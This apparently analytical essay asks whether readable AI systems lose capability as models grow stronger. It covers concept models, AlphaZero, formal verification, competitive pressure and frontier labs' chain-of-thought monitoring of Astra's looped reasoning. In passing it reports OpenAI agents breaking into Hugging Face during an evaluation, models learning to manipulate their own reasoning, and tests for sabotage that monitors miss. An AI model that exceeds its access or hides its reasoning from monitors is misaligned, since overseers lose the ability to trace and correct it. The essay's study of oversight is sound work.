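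Medicine gives little reason to expect that regulators elsewhere will insist on readable models if that means a large loss of accuracy. The pneumonia researchers accepted that loss by choice. American regulators authorise opaque imaging devices, and they relaxed their test for advisory software when AI made the test harder to meet. They can do this partly because a medical system can be checked without reading the model, by comparing its diagnoses with biopsies, later scans and what happens to patients. Where nobody can measure outcomes reliably, this kind of validation is a much weaker substitute for reading the model.

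## Does the cost grow as systems become more capable?

Most measurements of the capability cost so far come from one generation of models, and a cost that buyers accept today might be much larger in a few years. Whether it grows could depend on whether the system has a fixed list of concepts, has a list that people keep extending, or only has to give checkable answers.

### Why a fixed vocabulary should fall behind

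A better network can't increase I(C;Y), the information that a concept vocabulary C gives about the answer Y, because it depends on the task and the vocabulary. An unconstrained network can keep improving until it uses all the information the photograph X gives about the answer, I(X;Y). Unless information leaks around the concepts, anything the unconstrained network learns beyond the vocabulary should widen the gap between it and a network that must use the concepts.

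But a better network also detects the listed concepts more accurately, which helps the constrained model. Suppose that perfect detection of every concept would allow 90% accuracy. The other figures here are also invented:

| Network | Unconstrained | Limited to the concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Medium | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Strong | 98% | 89% | 9 points |

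The gap shrinks while the constrained model still has room to improve and grows once it nears its ceiling. Someone who compared only the weak and medium networks would see the gap shrinking and miss the later rise. On this task the gap can't go far above 10 points, however good the networks become. It could be much larger on harder tasks that people give only to stronger systems, because nobody chose the vocabulary for those tasks.

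There is some evidence that concept detection improves with more training compute. Guide Labs measured errors in detecting named concepts across training runs of about 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, using the same concept library for every model size. For diffusion models, the fitted curve implies that the error falls by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. Steerling-8B, trained with 7.6 × 10²² operations, came close to that prediction. For next-token models, the curve levels off near the lowest errors already measured. During Steerling-8B's main training run, the error fell early on and then slowly rose.

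Guide Labs reports a fixed offset in performance for its concept layer, but this does not test how far named concepts limit performance, because unnamed concepts and a residual carry whatever the named ones leave out. In image models, the gap that Tapli and colleagues measured shrank with a stronger backbone, but leakage can keep such gaps small. Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the listed concepts, and a stronger network might fit more of this information into its scores. When Saralajew and colleagues audited the bird photographs, the recorded attributes supported only about 37% accuracy, roughly half of what published concept models reach.

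### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs have long played better than any person. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

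AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The team chose positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involve something it learned late in training. For each position, the search gives a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The team then looked for a direction v in the network's representation that separates them:

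minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the representation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the representation after t moves of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, so the direction depends on few of the numbers in the representation. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

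Many of the resulting directions stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the team filtered them twice. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the network's representations of 17,184 positions from human games, and then from its representations of the same number of positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

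Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, so part of the improvement may come from easier puzzles or a general feel for how the program plays. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero had such a comparison, and that version learned a concept faster from the concept's own examples than from random positions.

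The study is therefore evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people can learn, but it is not evidence that it has untranslatable ones. One of the teachable concepts involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's bishop move provokes a small pawn advance, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four puzzles and in two of the last four.

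Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, apparently did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples. Two puzzles are too few to show that it can't be taught. The study also could not easily have found an untranslatable concept, because its first filter removed any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn.

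Teaching a concept is also different from naming it. The grandmasters learned from examples, and the study didn't produce definitions that an ordinary player could use to check a concept's score. If a vocabulary can grow only with this much effort from some of the world's best players, it will be hard to extend even when the accuracy gap stays small.

Some of AlphaZero's advantage may not require new concepts. Schut and colleagues suspect that it weighs familiar ones differently, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. A concept model could copy this with the same human concepts and a better final predictor. The study supports the premise of the argument that the cost grows, which is that a stronger system learns things outside the human vocabulary. But it doesn't measure how strong AlphaZero would be if it had to play through human concepts, or whether its share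 of unfamiliar concepts grew as it improved.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who was then at OpenAI, has a conjecture about how this might change with capability. evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes it as a curve with capability along the bottom and ease of interpretation up the side:

- Very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, has one weight per input.
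- Somewhat larger models are harder to read, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused approximations.
- As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and more familiar.
- Beyond human performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve falls again.

If Olah is right, a cost that falls up to human level would be a poor guide to the cost beyond it. But his curve is a sketch, with no measured values on either axis. The main evidence for the rising part, where concepts become clearer as models improve, is Olah's experience that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has clearer concepts than the older and weaker AlexNet.

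A commenter on the post asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that plays far better than people, would sit on the curve. Olah called any answer wild speculation but thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand them with effort, and expected the falling part of the curve to consist of very useful ideas that take more and more work to absorb. The AlphaZero study fits this description fairly well. On this view, people would take longer to learn each new concept from a stronger system, but wouldn't suddenly lose the ability to follow the system.

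Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, doubted the evidence. Image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but it is hard to be confident about those concepts without knowing how the network builds them. Filan added that a system's concepts can be simple but still hard to recover. For example, people easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't work out the details from the brain's wiring. Concepts may well become harder to recover with scale, since Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries of features.

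evhub thinks the final decline may come from assuming that the reader is an unaided person. Someone with AI assistance might be able to follow a much stronger model, though they would then have to trust the assistant's account of it.

### Do capable models settle on the same categories?

The most hopeful argument against a growing cost is that the world has natural categories that any good learner will find, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. To predict where a flock of birds will go, a person needs to know the species and the direction of flight, but has little need for the position of every feather. The same should be true of a neural network. If so, people should be able to recognise many of the concepts that a stronger model learns, and a growing vocabulary of human concepts could keep up with the model.

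AlphaZero offers some support for this. Although it learned without human games, Schut and colleagues found directions in its network that correspond to human chess concepts. On new examples, the directions satisfied the team's test 92% of the time for a set of strategic themes and 76% of the time for concepts taken from Stockfish, a chess program that uses many human ideas. Human players and AlphaZero seem to have independently arrived at many, but not all, of the same ideas.

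The related Platonic representation hypothesis proposes that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Researchers can test this by giving photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then checking whether photographs with similar representations in the first model have captions with similar representations in the second.

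Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures exaggerate this convergence, because making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even when they have no more in common. When they corrected for the scores that would arise by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the items, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how close they are.

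*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied in September that this comparison mixes up the difference between nearby and distant items with the difference between asking which items are related and asking exactly how far apart they are. When the paper separated the two, vision and language models converged on which items are related at both the local and the global scale, even after correction. As the test of distances became stricter, agreement weakened and improved less with model capacity.

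Both results are moderately encouraging for a growing vocabulary. A category such as "blackbirds" depends mainly on which items belong together, and more capable models seem to group items more similarly. But two models could both classify a bird as a blackbird and still give different scores for how much its wing resembles a typical red wing, so a precise concept score might not mean the same thing in a new model as in the old one.

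Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and co-authors compared the choices of vision models and people picking the odd one out from three pictures. A model's size and architecture made almost no difference to how well it matched people's choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. In 2025, Muttenthaler and another group trained vision models to follow human similarity judgements more closely, and the models also improved at several ordinary tasks. So greater capability alone may not give models human-like categories, though having them may not reduce performance.

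None of these studies measures the gap across a series of stronger models while extending the vocabulary for each one. The closest evidence comes from a single generation of models, where the image classifier LaBo closed most of its accuracy gap when given more concepts per class. Adding concepts may therefore recover much of the loss, as long as people can keep naming and checking them.

### Can checking replace reading?

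People may not need to share a system's concepts if they can check its answers another way. Formal verification is the strictest method. A person states a property, such as "this program never crashes", in a precise formal language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof in which every step must follow from fixed rules, and a small program called a proof checker tests each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is an excellent use of language models, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

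Proof checking also avoids a difficulty in the prover-verifier games, where the verifier worked best when its size relative to the solver was within a certain range. A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, however capable the system that wrote it.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be labour. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

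The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's proofs give a narrower guarantee. They cover 239 entry points, small test programs that developers normally run on large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs establish that these programs exit normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They also assume a simplified model of the chip and operating system. Because the guarantees differ, the person-years can't be converted directly into a saving. Still, verifying 123 libraries by hand would have been impractical for almost any organisation.

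Mathematics gives a clearer measure of the speed-up. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, which people had expected to take years. Greater capability made it much faster to produce answers in a checkable form.

The machine-checked proofs are not readable. The Fermat conversion has about 100,000 lines for each page of the original, and the software proofs described in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) average well over a million lines per library. People can still read the original proof of Fermat's theorem, but the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude proved in November 2026, had no human proof to start from. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the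 proof is 17.4 million lines long and that six checkers accepted it, although nobody could explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians can rely on the result, but they haven't yet gained the ideas they would normally get from a proof.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

People still have to check that the statement a proof establishes is the one the paper claims. Novaknown reports that of 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released with its mathematics papers, about 38, or roughly one in eight, didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed. The checker couldn't catch this because it tests only whether a proof establishes the statement in the file.

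Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but others make a similar point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a library proven never to crash could still send a user's password to a stranger.

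Formal verification therefore requires human concepts only in the specification, not in the reasoning. Claude can use any ideas to find a proof, but "crash" and "memory error" have to mean what people think they mean. This is a much lighter constraint than a concept layer, and it doesn't obviously become heavier as the model improves. A person who understands the statement of the Riemann hypothesis can rely on a checked proof of it, however long the proof is.

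Most of the tasks in earlier sections have no such statement to prove. Nobody can specify exactly which pixel values make a photograph show a red-winged blackbird, or which numbers in an X-ray make a diagnosis correct. A proof could establish narrower facts about a classifier, such as that a slight change in brightness never alters its answer. It couldn't show that the classifier relies on the bird rather than the reeds unless someone first defined "bird" and "reeds" formally, and those definitions would have to come from a vocabulary of human concepts.

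## Will competition favour systems whose concepts people cannot read?

A developer who keeps a system readable may have to sell something slower, dearer or less accurate than a rival's. The argument that competition will therefore favour unreadable systems has four premises:

- Unreadable systems perform better, or do the same work more cheaply.
- Buyers reward performance and low prices.
- Buyers don't pay enough extra for legibility to cover what it costs.
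- No rule binds every rival.

For language models, the worry is "neuralese", a nickname for latent reasoning. Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that plain English is not a particularly efficient medium for a model's reasoning, so competitive pressure might push companies to train models that use less of it.

### The argument as a game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a readable or an opaque system. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is what developer A earns and the second is what developer B earns:

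| | B readable | B opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A readable | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| A opaque | 12, 7 | 9, 9 |

Suppose two competing firms, A and B, each choose between a readable system and an opaque one. If B's system is readable, A earns 10 with a readable system and 12 with an opaque one. If B's system is opaque, A earns 7 with a readable system and 9 with an opaque one. Opacity earns A 2 more in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore choose opacity and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed readable. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The lost point could come from a price war that passes the savings from opacity on to customers, or from failures that nobody can trace.

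Suppose legibility is worth v to a developer that keeps it, perhaps because it makes faults easier to find. A readable system then earns 10 + v against 12 for an opaque one if the rival's system is readable, and 7 + v against 9 if the rival's is opaque. If v is more than 2, both developers keep their systems readable without any agreement. If v is 1.5, both still go opaque, and each earns 9 instead of 11.5, so developers can value legibility quite highly and still give it up. If the capability cost grows as systems improve, v has to grow too for systems to stay readable.

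Developers who face the same choice with every new model may be able to keep an agreement without outside enforcement. Suppose v is zero, and each developer stays readable until it discovers that the other has gone opaque, after which both are opaque for good. Let δ be how much a developer values the next generation's profits compared with this one's. If discovery takes k generations, staying readable pays at least as well as cheating when:

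δᵏ ≥ 2/3

δ has to be at least 0.67 if discovery takes one generation, and at least 0.87 if it takes three. An agreement is therefore much easier to keep when outsiders can quickly find out how a model works.

### Chess engines

A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed engine, long scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts such as material and king safety. On 6 August 2020 the project added a neural network that scores positions from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 very fast games and 89.5 over 40,000 slightly slower ones. A lead of 93 Elo points means winning about 63% of the available game points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the first full release with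 the network, that September, was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous version.

The project kept the old formula for almost three more years but stopped improving it. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the formula's deletion, explains that developers had hoped the formula would suggest further inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize". By then the engine used it only when a large material advantage had nearly decided the game, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. Deleting it removed about a quarter of the code and weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo points.

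Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* dates the removal of Stockfish's classical evaluation formula from the development version to 11 July 2023. The project's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, gives August 2023 and rates the formula about 250 rating points below the neural network. With that gap, the network would win about 81% of the game points. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula, and a second, smaller network took over the easily decided positions.

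The gap between the readable evaluation and its competitor grew from about 90 points to about 250 in three years. It must have grown partly because the developers stopped working on the readable evaluation, so the figures don't show how good a readable evaluation could have become with the same effort.

Chess fits the four premises unusually well. Developers can measure strength over tens of thousands of games, users can download the strongest engine for free, and no rule requires an engine to explain its moves. A bad evaluation harms nobody, so the value of legibility, v, is close to zero. Chess is therefore good evidence of what happens when v is that low, but weaker evidence about medicine or lending, where v is higher.

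Human concepts have since returned to Stockfish as inputs to its neural network. In November 2025, developers added inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), the change took more than half a year and gained about 14 Elo points in one test. Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. The developers chose these concepts because they make the engine stronger. The network can combine them in any way, so a person still can't read why it prefers one position to another.

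### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, he wrote, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power, through search or learning, overtakes them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A hand-written concept vocabulary is also built-in knowledge, so if the pattern continues, developers will eventually discard it.

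Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied the same year that the systems Sutton praised still contain much human design. For example, people designed image networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture, and people labelled the training images. Stockfish's threat inputs support this reply. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected that learning from scratch wins only where data are plentiful, and that built-in knowledge helps when data are scarce or conditions change. This fits the results for KnoBo, a medical concept model, which did much better than opaque models when a correlation that served as a shortcut in the training data later reversed.

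A more important limit for readability is that Sutton's essay is about what makes systems perform well. It supports the premise that unreadable systems perform better, but it isn't evidence about what buyers will pay for. General methods can also produce readable text. Reasoning models, for example, get much of their ability from large-scale reinforcement learning and still write out a chain of thought.

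### Self-driving cars

Driving is a harder case for the selection argument. In a modular system, one part turns the sensor data into a list of named objects, such as cars and cyclists, with their positions and speeds. Another predicts where each will go, and a planner chooses a path. After a near miss, an engineer can check whether the system failed to detect the cyclist or predicted the wrong movement. An end-to-end system uses a single network trained to turn sensor data into a path or steering command. It can use cues that the list of objects leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance, but its mistakes are harder to trace.

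Tesla moved much closer to the end-to-end design in early 2024. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network trained on millions of video clips. Tesla's engineers have kept some readable outputs, though. In 2025 the company's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described a driving network that can also report the objects and occupied space around the car. These reports help with debugging, but the steering doesn't have to depend on them.

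Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has kept more of the modular structure. In late 2025 it described a system whose parts train together and exchange learned numbers. The system also produces named objects and road features, which it uses to check a planned path. Waymo has tested a purer end-to-end design too, a 2024 research model called EMMA that goes from camera images to a path. In one test, EMMA's planning improved by 6.7% when it first wrote out its reasoning in readable form.

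Waymo and Tesla have both moved towards learned connections between the parts of their driving systems, while keeping some named concepts. We can't tell from their safety records how much those concepts limit capability, because Waymo's cars also use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras. Unlike chess programmers, both companies have to explain crashes, which probably gives them a reason to keep some outputs that people can read.

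### Where the frontier developers stand

Astra is the clearest case of a leading language model moving towards opaque reasoning, because OpenAI built loops into part of it. Hashim reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it has to write something down. If the figure is right, Astra must still write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that the loops don't build up a hidden memory over a whole answer, and that OpenAI probably used fewer loops than it could have in practice.

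Forkast cites a report in *The Information* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar techniques, though they may not release systems that use them. Several safety researchers told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since rivals might copy the technique and take it further.

OpenAI publicly describes an "ongoing commitment" not to apply training pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In its safety document for Astra, it also promises not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, objects that this promise is vague and should name the limit. Without a specific number, outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has broken the promise.

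Commitments about training can also fail by accident. The same post reports that Anthropic accidentally applied pressure to its models' chains of thought, as Google did in its small training run.

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about how much readable reasoning matters. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wants leading developers to commit never to train a frontier model that can't be monitored. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is too brittle to be the basis of a long-term safety strategy, and wouldn't require as a matter of principle that people be able to read a model's chain of thought. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls monitoring the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He isn't too worried about doubling GPT-4's depth, but fears a gradual move to models that loop through their layers many times.

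Achiam may well be right about the long term. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" but says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

- Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
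- They can do more without writing anything down.

None of these requires a company to choose an opaque design. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether greater capability explains the whole decline in monitorability, because Astra's fell further than earlier trends would suggest.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines a leading American company adopting neuralese in March 2027. In the scenario, automated researchers find a way to supplement a model's written reasoning with a "higher-bandwidth thought process" that has its own memory.

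When news of Astra's loops broke in September 2026, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote that reality was moving faster than the scenario. After Pachocki gave the depth figure, Larsen called the change "only a minor increase" in how much a model can reason without writing. His later assessment seems right. The scenario correctly predicted the direction of change, but its fictional model carries thoughts and memories from step to step without words, while Astra only does somewhat more computation before each token. It is too early to judge the scenario's date of March 2027.

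### Who has paid for legibility?

Companies have their own reasons to keep systems readable, so v is not zero. How much they spend on readability is better evidence of the size of v than their statements of concern.

The best evidence comes from debugging and internal oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which relies heavily on chains of thought. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors, and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers.

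Using a fifth more computing power for monitoring is a substantial increase, but it covers only reading the text, not keeping it readable. The increase is also smaller than the reductions that some studies attribute to looped models. If an ordinary model needs 100 units of computing power, monitoring raises the total to 120. A looped model that matched it with 50% to 90% less computing power would need only 10 to 50 units before any monitoring. This comparison overstates the pressure on OpenAI, which can use some loops and still read much of the reasoning, but it shows why a rival might be tempted to use more loops.

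OpenAI may have directly given up some efficiency for legibility by limiting the loops. It hasn't published how much better Astra would be with more of them, so the size of the loss is unknown. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. That delay was for safety in general, so only part of it can be attributed to keeping reasoning readable.

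Pachocki expects developers' confidence in their monitoring to increasingly limit progress. If he is right, v should rise with capability, because a company can't safely deploy a powerful model if it can't tell what the model is doing. This would be the strongest commercial reason to keep models readable. But it depends on developers stopping when they lack monitoring, and a company in a close race may not stop.

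Opacity has a commercial advantage besides efficiency. Competitors can train their own models on a leading model's written reasoning, and Kahn notes that hiding part of it makes copying harder. OpenAI hid the full chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, so they benefited less than OpenAI did from the model's readable reasoning. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, and that preventing copying was secondary.

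There is much less evidence on liability. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. A company that can't explain a harmful decision may struggle to defend that decision in court. But written reasoning could also help the other side, for example by showing that a model had detected a danger and continued anyway. There is no clear case of an AI developer accepting a less capable model to reduce its legal risk.

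Customers in regulated trades have sometimes accepted less capable systems because they could understand them, as lenders did when they avoided machine learning, but they have less reason to do so as they grow more confident in explanations produced after the fact. For language models, The Stack suggests that Astra's reduced monitorability could be an obstacle for organisations in the European Union, where high-risk systems must keep logs, though it doesn't report any lost sales.

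### Can developers agree not to race?

In the game, each developer would do better if a rule bound both to keep their systems readable. Researchers at several AI developers have at least agreed on some principles. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki was an author and that Redwood Research, where one of Astra's most prominent critics works, was also represented. But the authors wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

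The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went a little further in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish standard tests of monitorability and, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The "all else equal" condition leaves out the difficult case, in which such training would improve a product and a rival is already doing it.

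A stricter agreement could limit either a model's design or its test results, and the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* sets out both options. The opening post proposes a test under which companies would use a model internally only if it fails to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after serious efforts to draw out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice, so a company that learned to read neuralese could use it.

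One reply is that the architecture should be restricted as well, because tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people already know to look for. Tests also come after a company has paid for the training run, when staff have strong reasons to interpret doubtful results in the model's favour. In the game, a developer that has already trained an opaque model would have to pay r to train a readable replacement. Legibility would then have to be worth more than 2 + r, compared with 2 before training.

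One argument for waiting is that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next model after clear evidence of harm than to win a ban beforehand. But that evidence may come late. A new architecture might make little difference at first but speed up the growth of unwritten reasoning over several generations, and by then a company may depend on the architecture. This is a good reason to set some limit on design early, even a provisional one.

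Any limit needs a measure that outsiders can check. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure from Google DeepMind that estimates how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without putting it into words. The measure depends on the model's design, so a company could calculate it before an expensive training run.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report this depth for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They wouldn't need to see the designs, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough. Companies would also publish how they intend to weigh performance against monitorability. Rivals would find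 out sooner if a company switched to an opaque design, which makes an agreement easier to keep, though the proposal wouldn't prevent the switch.

Binding rules are further off. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, TNW notes. The report must cover the company's evaluations, but this disclosure requirement sets no minimum level of readability. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who proposed a US-led body similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

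Such a body could bind the three companies most likely to set the precedent, but would have no obvious authority over developers elsewhere. The technique is not secret, either. Raschka compares Astra's loops with the repeated layers in Nanbeige 4.2, a model from a Chinese lab.
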